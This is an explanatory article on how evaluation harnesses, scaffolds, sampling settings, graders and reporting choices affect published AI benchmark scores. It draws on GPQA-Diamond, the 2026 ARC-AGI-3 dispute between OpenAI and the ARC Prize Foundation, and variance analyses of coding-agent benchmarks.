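# Who controls the test: how evaluation harnesses, graders and answer keys shape reported AI performance

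## What an evaluation harness does and who controls it

An evaluation harness is the software that runs an AI model on a set of tasks and records a score. The tasks and their correct answers make up a benchmark, such as a few hundred science exam questions or a collection of bugs to fix in real programs. Vendors, the companies that develop or sell models, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use them to compare models and judge how fast the field is moving. A score depends on the software and decisions involved in the test as well as on the model, though people tend to quote it as a property of the model. Whoever controls that software and those decisions can change the score without changing the model.

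"Harness" also has a narrower meaning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it as the prompts, tools, memory, retries and other structures that let a model carry out a task. Other writers call that part the scaffold, so they can use "harness" for the whole apparatus, including the marking.

### From prompt to published number

GPQA-Diamond is a widely used set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Before a model sees any of them, someone has to decide which ones to include in the test. Evaluators use different versions of a benchmark and sometimes leave items out. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, pointed out that OpenAI had tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, because of trouble with its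 infrastructure.

The harness then inserts the question and its four options into a prompt template, after the instructions. The evaluator can reword the instructions, label the options with letters or digits, and shuffle their order.

The evaluator also chooses the sampling settings. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the model always takes the most likely token. The evaluator also limits how much the model may reason and how long its reply may be, and the length limit can affect the score more than anything else. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the cap on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18%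 with a cap of 1,024. At 256 tokens, the harness cut off 59% of the answers before they finished, and the resulting score of 51.55% makes the model look mediocre.

A multiple-choice question needs little scaffolding, but an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, needs much more. On coding tasks, changing the scaffold can move the score by ten points or more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that how much this reorders the models depends on the benchmark. Agents also need an execution environment, usually a virtual machine or an isolated container. A missing file can make a task impossible, and internet access can let the agent look up the answer.

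The model may run on another company's computers, which the harness reaches through an API (a programming interface). That company can serve a compressed copy of the model or cut its replies short, so two services offering a model under the same name can get different scores.

The grader has to find the answer in a model's reply before marking it. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's replies and marked the same text under three extraction rules. The score was 90.37% with a rule that took the last number in the reply and 87.87% with one that accepted only a number after a set marker. A looser rule, which searched for certain phrases and equals signs, gave 54.59%. Some harnesses use likelihood scoring, which doesn't require a reply. They compute the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its choice.

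The grader compares the answer it has extracted with the answer key, and if the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked incorrect. OpenAI lists incorrect keys among the "broken problems" it considers common enough to treat as a standard risk.

After the answers are marked, the evaluator chooses whether to report the score from a single run, the average of many runs, or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in several attempts. Epoch AI says that GPQA-Diamond scores are usually averaged over 8 to 32 runs. Someone also decides whether a crashed request counts as a wrong answer or gets another try.

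### The score as a function of its parts

Write *M* for the model and *h* for everything else: task set, prompt, sampling settings, scaffold, environment, access, grader, key and reporting rule. The score is then

S = f(M, h).

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use much the same notation for agents, with *h* covering mainly the scaffold. Now suppose that one report gives a score for model A under setup *h₁* and another gives a score for model B under *h₂*. The gap between the two splits exactly into two pieces:

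f(A, h₁) − f(B, h₂) = [f(A, h₁) − f(B, h₁)] + [f(B, h₁) − f(B, h₂)].

The left-hand bracket compares the two models under one setup. The right-hand bracket measures how much the change of setup altered model B's score. Suppose a vendor reports 80% for its own model and copies 76% from a rival's report, a gap of four points. If the rival's model would score 79% under the vendor's setup, one point of the gap comes from the difference between the models and three come from the difference in setup. Readers cannot work out this split from the two published numbers alone. When *h₁* and *h₂* are the same, the right-hand bracket is zero, which is the reason for holding the other parts fixed.

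Few technical reports on AI models include reruns of the competing models under a common setup. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), found that eight did, while 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

Even with *h* held fixed, the left-hand bracket contains *h₁*, so models ranked under one shared setup may rank differently under another. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, put 3,679 multiple-choice questions to 12 open models under 26 setups, all of kinds that published evaluations use. The model gemma4-31b came first in all twelve setups that only labelled the options with letters. When digits replaced the letters, qwen3-14b came first in all six setups. It won eight setups in total, with a median lead of about 98 questions, too large to put down to luck. Gemma4-31b's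 score ranged from 31% to 89% across setups. Parupudi notes that the models have at most 70 billion parameters, that the questions all have four options, and that two setups with likelihood scoring account for much of the spread. A reader who thinks likelihood scoring is unsuitable for chat models can discard those two setups, and the top model still changes when digits replace letters.

When a change of setup affects some models more than others, statisticians call it an interaction between model and setup. Zhang and colleagues propose two ways of dealing with it. An evaluator can use the same setup for every model and claim only a ranking under that setup, or can run every model under several setups and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the setups and particular pairings of the two. When they took the second approach with three models and three scaffolds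 on coding tasks, changing the scaffold affected the scores more than changing the model did.

### Four versions of one simple test

Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that no two agreed, even though it should be among the easiest benchmarks to implement correctly. It needs no tools or environment, and every question has four options.

| Implementation | Instructions to the model | System message | Default temperature |
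|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and invites step-by-step thinking | None | 0.0 (for models reached by API) |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Fixes the format of the last line and asks for step-by-step thinking | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Gives the question first, then asks for a letter | None | 1.0 |
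| Groq's openbench | Fixes the format of the last line, with no request to think step by step | A one-line greeting to a "helpful assistant" | 0.5 |

A system message is a standing instruction that the model receives before the question. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Vendors advertise margins of about six points, but with only 198 questions, a difference of that size may be due to chance.

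The reason lies in the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically stray if the evaluator drew another set of questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked simply right or wrong. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.77, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and n = 198, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030, or about three percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured 77% is compatible with anything from about 71% to 83%.

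The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. Its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 4.2 points for scores of 74% and 80%. The difference would have to exceed 1.96 times that, about 8.3 points, to be statistically significant by the conventional test, so a six-point gap is not significant. Detecting a gap that size would take roughly 380 questions, nearly twice as many as GPQA-Diamond has.

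This calculation slightly overstates how much of the gap chance could explain, because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Every setting used the same 198 questions, and a question that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under another. Comparing the results question by question removes the noise that the two runs share. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would drop to about three points and the gap would be borderline significant. However, 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several results, and the extremes of a group are further apart than a typical pair. The most telling evidence is Epoch AI's remark that repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much. Epoch AI also found that vendors' published scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent runs. On this benchmark, with current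 reasoning models, the choice of prompt probably does little harm.

### Noise, bias and interest

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this noise into prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains only some of the equally good questions it could have included. Averaging over many runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a simple comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs lowers this to between two and four points.

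*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The simple standard error is valid for estimates of the wider accuracy but too large for estimates of accuracy on the benchmark itself.

Random variation between runs can also be mistaken for an effect of the setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that, on one set of agent tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold altered the same share. To attribute a few changed results to a new setup, an evaluator needs to know how many would have changed on a rerun of the old one.

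Unlike noise, bias does not average out. A length cap that cuts off a wordy model will do so on every run, so averaging a thousand runs only gives a more precise wrong number. If the vendor's own model is terse, the same cap favours the vendor. Reporting only the best result also turns noise into bias. Suppose a vendor tries four equally good prompts once each, and single runs scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the four scores will be about two points too high on average, even though the vendor really did measure it.

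*One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with the scores they get across a range of plausible prompts. For most models, the published score was above the median across those prompts. The paper calls this practice "prompt hacking" and adds that it need not be intentional, since a developer may just report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

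Deliberate manipulation means choosing a setting because it misleads, for instance by giving a rival a cap known to truncate its answers. A reasonable choice by an interested party can skew a comparison just as much. A vendor knows which prompt format its model learned in training and has no good reason to test with another. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in this field, supports the vendor's choice, because a prompt that suits a model badly gives an evaluator little evidence of what the model can do. But the vendor's engineers know less about a rival's model and have less reason to spend a week improving its score, so the reported gap between the models is too wide even though no one has cheated.

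Readers can't tell from a score why an evaluator chose a particular setup, so it is more useful to ask how the choice was made. The International Network advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on one portion of the questions and report results on another that they have not looked at. It also recommends writing down the plan before the model arrives. Both steps restrain honest evaluators as well as dishonest ones. OpenAI separates the claim that a model can do something, for which the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, from the claim that one model beats another, which requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. A vendor's best-effort score is good evidence that its model can do the task. Printing that score in a chart beside a rival's score from a default setup may lead readers to conclude that the vendor's model is better, which the comparison does not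 support.

### Who controls each part

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting benchmark results, labels each score as first-party, third-party or collaborative according to who reported it. Control over an evaluation is divided more finely than these labels show. The table shows the usual division for a closed model, which runs only on computers the vendor chooses.

| Part | Vendor tests its own model | Outsider tests through the vendor's API | Vendor commissions a benchmark |
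|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Vendor chooses among existing benchmarks | Outsider | Contractor writes it; vendor pays and may own it |
| Prompt, sampling, scaffold | Vendor | Outsider, within what the API allows | Whoever runs the test |
| Execution environment | Vendor | Outsider | Whoever runs the test |
| Model access | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Grader | Vendor | Outsider | Whoever runs the test |
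| Answer key | Vendor has a copy | Outsider, if the key is private | Contract decides; vendor may hold it |
| Choice of runs to report | Vendor | Outsider, subject to any access agreement | Each party for its own runs, subject to the contract |

The model-access row is the same in every column. An outsider who writes every prompt and marks every answer still depends on the vendor to serve the stated model with the requested settings. The outsider can avoid this dependence by running a private copy of an open-weight model, but that creates new ways to misconfigure it. Using an API also sends the questions to the vendor's servers, so an unpublished test is only semi-private from its first use, even if the outsider never shares the answers.

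A company that pays for a benchmark, as OpenAI did for the FrontierMath problems, can have access to the questions and answer key for a test of its own models. The natural safeguard is a holdout set, which consists of problems or answers that the benchmark's developer withholds so that it can check the company's scores on material the company has not seen.

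## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over how a model's memory is handled

An agent's scaffold determines what information it can carry from one step to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, publicly disagreed about how a scaffold should do this for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar computer games that the foundation had launched in March. In September, the foundation tested one OpenAI model under two arrangements. The model's best scores were 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

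### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games. On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and replies with one action, which can be a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. The board changes only when the model acts, so there is no in-game penalty for thinking slowly. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanics introduced in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first exposure.

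Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games for its official scores and reserves another 55 for a competition.

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model takes on a level with the number that a typical successful person took on a first attempt:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²,

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning does not count as an action. Later levels weigh more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. A model that plays the first two levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%, for that game. If it took twice as many actions on those two levels, it would score 5%. The benchmark score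 is the average over all games.

Forgetting lowers a model's score under this formula. If the model loses its record of what a key does, it has to press the key again, and every repeated experiment counts as an action. Squaring the ratio then makes the drop in score larger.

### What the model could see on a later turn

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Private reasoning is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before its visible reply. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

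Suppose a model guesses on its first turn that the blue block is the player and presses a key to test this. On its second turn, it receives the first grid, its own reply and the new grid. If its reply contained only the name of the key, the model no longer has its guess or plan and must work out from the two grids why it pressed that key. After it reasons again and acts, it loses the new reasoning too. Many turns later, the harness also deletes the first grid and the first reply.

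OpenAI replaced both features with retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the private text in the conversation from turn to turn. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the model can continue from the summary. The table shows what happens to the material from the first turn under each arrangement.

| Material from turn 1 | Official harness, turn 2 | Official harness, after the limit | Retained reasoning with compaction |
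|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Visible | Deleted | Visible, later summarised |
| Action | Visible | Deleted | Visible, later summarised |
| Notes in the visible reply | Visible | Deleted | Visible, later summarised |
| Private reasoning | Deleted | Deleted | Available, later summarised |

A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the 175,000-character limit holds at most 42 grids. Those grids cover fewer actions when some actions set off animations of several frames. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions even at an efficient pace, so a model playing it well would no longer see its first moves by the time it finished.

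The official harness did give a model one way to carry its conclusions from one turn to the next, which was to write them in the visible reply, next to the action. Its prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Some models did this far more than others. ARC Prize reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread of results from 1 June, that OpenAI's and Google's models, unlike others, tended to return an action without notes. It reworded the prompt to invite notes explicitly, but did not retest the six models it had already scored because it estimated that this would cost $40,000.

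The same thread includes a failure that could be due to the model or the harness. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, spent about 490 actions on one level, cycling through five contradictory theories of how the game worked. ARC Prize presented this as a failure mode of the model. But if the July limit already applied, the model could not see most of those actions, including the ones that had refuted its earlier theories. Determining which explanation is right requires changing the harness and running the game again, because the transcript alone does not settle it.

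### OpenAI's experiment

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. When OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI attributes the saving to shorter deliberation, because Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every action. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, Sol finished all six levels.

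A gain of 25 points across 25 games is equivalent to more than six games going from zero to full marks, so luck in a single game cannot explain it. Because the score uses a squared ratio, though, tripling it does not mean that Sol played three times as efficiently. If Sol had completed the same levels both times, cutting its actions by a factor of about 1.7 would have been enough to triple the score. But it also completed more levels, so both improvements contributed to the rise.

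OpenAI gave no separate score for each setting, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference in score came from keeping the reasoning and how much from summarising old turns. It also set the limit at 175,000 tokens, whereas the official harness counted characters. OpenAI considers the two similar because nearly all the text is grids and its software turns each grid character into one token.

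Many readers saw the result presented as a jump from 7.8% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts those two figures side by side, but the first is from the semi-private set of games and the second is from the public set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists Sol's official scores as 7.78% on the semi-private set and 13.33% on the public set. Comparing the two public scores, 13.3% and 38.3%, isolates the effect of the harness and gives a factor of 2.9, rather than the 4.9 from the mixed comparison.

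A larger problem with the claim in The Decoder's headline is that it compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored under the official harness on the semi-private games. The two results differ in model, harness and task set, and there is no reliable way to convert scores on one set into scores on the other. The launch paper describes the public games as easier, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them against 1.5% on the semi-private ones. But ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private ones.

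### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation ran its own tests of the model on the semi-private games, using two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the vendor's own features for managing a long conversation, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

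| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

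The two best scores come from different effort levels, 62.7% from max and 99.9% from high. No single number describes the effect of the harness, because it depends on how much the model reasons. The harness made a difference of 80.5 points at low effort, 45.1 at high and 35.9 at max.

The Provider Adapter scores differ by less than the value of two games, so their order means little. Each score comes from a single run, and one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points. With the Standard harness, the scores span 45 points. They fall and then rise as effort decreases, with "none" scoring twice as high as "low". One possible reason is that a model with private reasoning switched off does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves, while a model at low effort does some of its thinking privately and loses it. ARC Prize offers no explanation, and a single run per setting is weak evidence,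 but the pattern is what one would expect if deleting private reasoning caused much of the harm.

The Provider Adapter harness produced better scores, and each of its runs cost less than the Standard run at the same effort. On games the model solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of a model repeatedly rediscovering what it had already worked out.

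### Whether the Standard harness is the one from July

The foundation introduced the name "Standard" after the July dispute and described the harness more favourably than OpenAI had, emphasising the notes a model may keep rather than the reasoning that is deleted. Both descriptions fit the same design. Models could already keep notes before July, since the launch prompt said that the reply would carry over and the June revision only made the invitation to keep notes clearer. The foundation also defines the Provider Adapter by its preservation of hidden reasoning between requests, which distinguishes it from the Standard harness only if that harness still discards the reasoning.

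ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* assigns every ARC-AGI-3 result to one of two harnesses, Standard or Provider Adapter. Sol's official score predates the Provider Adapter, so it belongs under Standard, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* classifies it the same way. September's Standard harness therefore handles private reasoning in the same way as the harness OpenAI criticised. It is less certain whether the Standard harness still drops old messages at 175,000 characters, because neither the September results nor the testing policy mentions the limit.

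This identification makes it possible to separate the improvement in the model from the change of harness. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledged making it in its own launch coverage. Both models have semi-private scores at max effort, which allow a cleaner calculation. On those scores, Astra's 98.6% is 90.8 points above Sol's 7.8%. Replacing Sol with Astra under the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 of those points, and moving Astra to the Provider Adapter accounts for the other 35.9. The split would be different if the harness were changed first, but calculating it that way requires a semi-private score for Sol with the Provider Adapter, which the foundation has not published.

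### The case for each side

The ARC Prize Foundation wants to compare models on the same minimal interface. The Standard harness supplies everything a player needs to solve a game and lets the model decide what to write down. The foundation argues that an artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as people do, should succeed under those conditions. In its original paper, it wrote that such a system would not need "task-specific external handholding". A common interface also prevents one vendor's better memory software from affecting the comparison.

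Astra's results give this argument some support. Under the same restrictions that limited Sol to 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, partly because it took better notes. The Standard harness tests a model's skill at deciding what to record, and Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it still had to carry out.

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and with summaries when a conversation grows long. ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run the models the same way. OpenAI argues that a harness that deletes the reasoning tests a model under conditions it wasn't trained for and that customers seldom use, so a low score mainly reflects that mismatch. OpenAI adds that it previously traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages.

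The foundation's comparison with people also supports OpenAI's argument. ARC Prize says it tries to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure. Its human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking on the previous move. The games would have been much harder for them if they had lost every unspoken thought after each move.

A uniform rule also affects models differently. Discarding private reasoning takes nearly everything from a model that returns only an action, but little from one that habitually explains itself in its reply. The foundation had noticed this difference between vendors in June. According to The Decoder, critics also asked whether the foundation had reached OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the interface was less neutral than described.

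When every vendor supplies its preferred memory features, as in OpenAI's approach, the score reflects both those features and the model, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. This is a problem for researchers who want to know whether the models themselves are getting better at learning, though it hardly matters to customers who will buy the two together.

Both sides had something to gain. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model set the record of 30.2% on 24 July. OpenAI published its higher figure five days later, in a post that also urged developers to move to its newer interface. In September, the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9% without naming the harness. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%. That is the Provider Adapter score at max effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched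 to the best of the six results before publication, a small change of 1.3 points.

The foundation benefits when its benchmark stays hard. At launch, it presented ARC-AGI-3 as the only general test of agents that AI had not yet mastered, and a harness that keeps scores low prolongs that status. But the foundation ran the Provider Adapter itself and published a near-perfect score on the day of Astra's release, which ended the benchmark's usefulness as a measure of the best models. It probably would not have done this if it were determined to protect its test.

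### General settings and scaffolds built for the games

François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks and co-founded the foundation, responded to OpenAI's experiment by proposing limits on harnesses. He would prohibit those "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He would allow general-purpose settings if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every user of the interface can turn them on. Chollet acknowledged that vendors' different settings create "a potential parity issue" but considered this tolerable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

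Retained reasoning and compaction count as permitted, since OpenAI built them for its products and sells them to everyone. The foundation's evidence for excluding the other kind comes from an experiment with researchers at Duke University, who built a harness while working with three public games. The harness let the model search its record of past moves with Python code, so it could retrieve an old observation without keeping the whole history in its context. The foundation then tested the harness on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

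The foundation concluded that the performance of such harnesses on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. These two results are weaker evidence for that than they first appear, because neither game was among the three the researchers had used, yet the harness transferred almost perfectly to one and failed completely on the other.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 50.2% on all 25 public games, reported by the same Duke researchers for what appears to be the same harness. Even if the model had full marks on the three games they started with, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. That is well below its performance on the familiar games but far above the under 1% that the best models scored on the semi-private set without a harness, so the harness partly generalised. Other approaches did worse. For example, the foundation adapted OpenClaw,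 a general agent harness, to the games with memory and code execution, and it scored 5.2%.

Chollet's boundary is easier to defend as a way to keep the designer's ingenuity out of the score than on the claim that specialised scaffolds never transfer. *ARC-AGI-3* observes that a designer can raise scores just by choosing which tools to supply, and a designer who has played the public games chooses with them in mind. But a technique that Chollet would exclude this year could qualify next year as a general setting. The paper expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to end up behind vendors' interfaces, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The foundation also concedes that a vendor might already be running tools behind its interface, where an outside tester cannot see them.

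### Later high scores and the games they used

Specialised harnesses soon brought older models close to a perfect score on the public games. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Zeng and colleagues reran games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result, which biases the figure upward, but not enough to explain so large a gap.

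Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public set. The project also let agents read one another's notes, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 37.33% to 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that one model can teach another, but reading a manual gives an agent prior knowledge of the game, and the benchmark's human baseline assumes that players have none.

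Nvidia's NOOA harness, which saves what it learns in memory or in written files, scored 85.1% on the public set in July, according to the company's own report to the community leaderboard. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness later took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but does not specify which games it played. The 30.2% is a semi-private score, while the perfect result very probably comes from the public set, because the foundation does not release the semi-private games and all the ARC-AGI-3 harness scores on its community leaderboard are from the public set. If so, the reported rise compares scores from two different sets of games, as did the comparison of 7.8% with 38.3%.

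### Whether rival models have comparable results

Unless rival models ran with their own vendors' memory features, Astra's 99.9% does not support a claim that OpenAI leads. By late November, several other models had scores near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. The table does not name the harness for any of them, although the foundation promises in its policy to label each result clearly.

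The harness can be identified for some of the models in the table. GPT-6's score of 99.95% matches Astra's Provider Adapter run, not its Standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 also reached 100% with a provider adapter. The harness used for the Google and Anthropic models is still unknown, and the ranking depends on it. If they used provider adapters, they are practically level with OpenAI's models, since the gap between 97.46% and 100% amounts to less than one and a half games out of 55. If Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% with the Standard harness, it beat Astra's best Standard result by 36 points.

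The July contest between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remains unresolved because it is unknown which plays better with its reasoning intact. The table still lists them at 30.16% and 7.78%, respectively. The foundation has published no Provider Adapter score for either, and it tested Opus 5 only at high effort because time was short.

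## Coding benchmarks and the effect of scaffolds and hardware

The evidence in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute came from a few runs of a few models. There is far more evidence on coding, because many teams have run the same models in different scaffolds and published the results. Most of it comes from three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from real open-source Python projects, and an agent resolves an issue when its change to the code passes the project's hidden tests. SWE-bench Pro draws on actively maintained projects and requires larger changes that span several files. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and software. A test script checks the result.

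### How far the scaffold moves a score

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% with SWE-agent, a scaffold that academics built, and 72% to 75% with xAI's own scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models on that benchmark, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

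Zhang and colleagues, who collected the Grok and Claude figures, compared the Claude result with the differences between models. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with SEAL, a range of 4.9 points. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by almost twice that range. This comparison somewhat overstates the scaffold's general importance, because models at the top of a ranking are bound to score close together, and a list that included lower-ranked models would show a wider spread. But buyers usually choose among the leaders, so the narrow range is the relevant one for them.

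### Separating the model from the scaffold

*How good is your harness?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a statistical method to attribute the differences in agents' scores to their models and their scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In its simplest form, a decomposition of this kind treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect.

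The model effect is the amount by which a model's average over all the scaffolds exceeds the overall average. The scaffold effect is the same quantity for a scaffold, averaged over all the models. The pair effect is whatever remains in the score of one particular model in one particular scaffold, and it measures the interaction between the two. Take these invented scores:

| | Scaffold P | Scaffold Q | Average |
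|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| Average | 65% | 57% | 61% |

Model A has an effect of −1 point and scaffold P an effect of +4, so without an interaction A would score 61 − 1 + 4 = 64% in P. It scores 70%, so the pair effect is +6. The other three pair effects are −6, −6 and +6.

If μ stands for a model effect and δ for a pair effect, A's lead over B in scaffold *s* is

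lead = (μ_A − μ_B) + (δ_A,s − δ_B,s).

A's lead over B is −2 + 12 = 10 points with scaffold P and −2 − 12 = −14 points with scaffold Q. The order reverses whenever the pair effects are larger than the difference between the models and have the opposite sign. One evaluator could rank A first using only P and another could rank B first using only Q, without either making a mistake. Averaging does not produce a neutral ranking either. B leads on average here, but adding a third scaffold that behaved like P would put A ahead by two points.

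Changing the scaffold can greatly lower two models' scores without changing the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues cite results on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents under common scaffolds. When a general-purpose scaffold replaced SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Each lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22. The scores of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, differed by nearly 48 points between the two scaffolds, so the swap affected it more than the other two.

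On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How good is your harness?* found that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 143 runs of the same benchmark and attributed 88% of the variance in agents' ability to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the particular pairing of the two.

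Bulut works from individual tasks instead of total scores. If *p* is the probability that an agent solves a given task, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty.

The log-odds on the left-hand side can take any value, so the effects can add up without pushing the probability above 100%. The method estimates how widely each effect varies and compares the variances. Bulut also refitted the equation without the pair term, and the fit worsened by more than chance would explain on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified. The interaction is therefore probably real but small. It may be smaller than the estimate, because the pair term also absorbs any other difference between runs with the same labels, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

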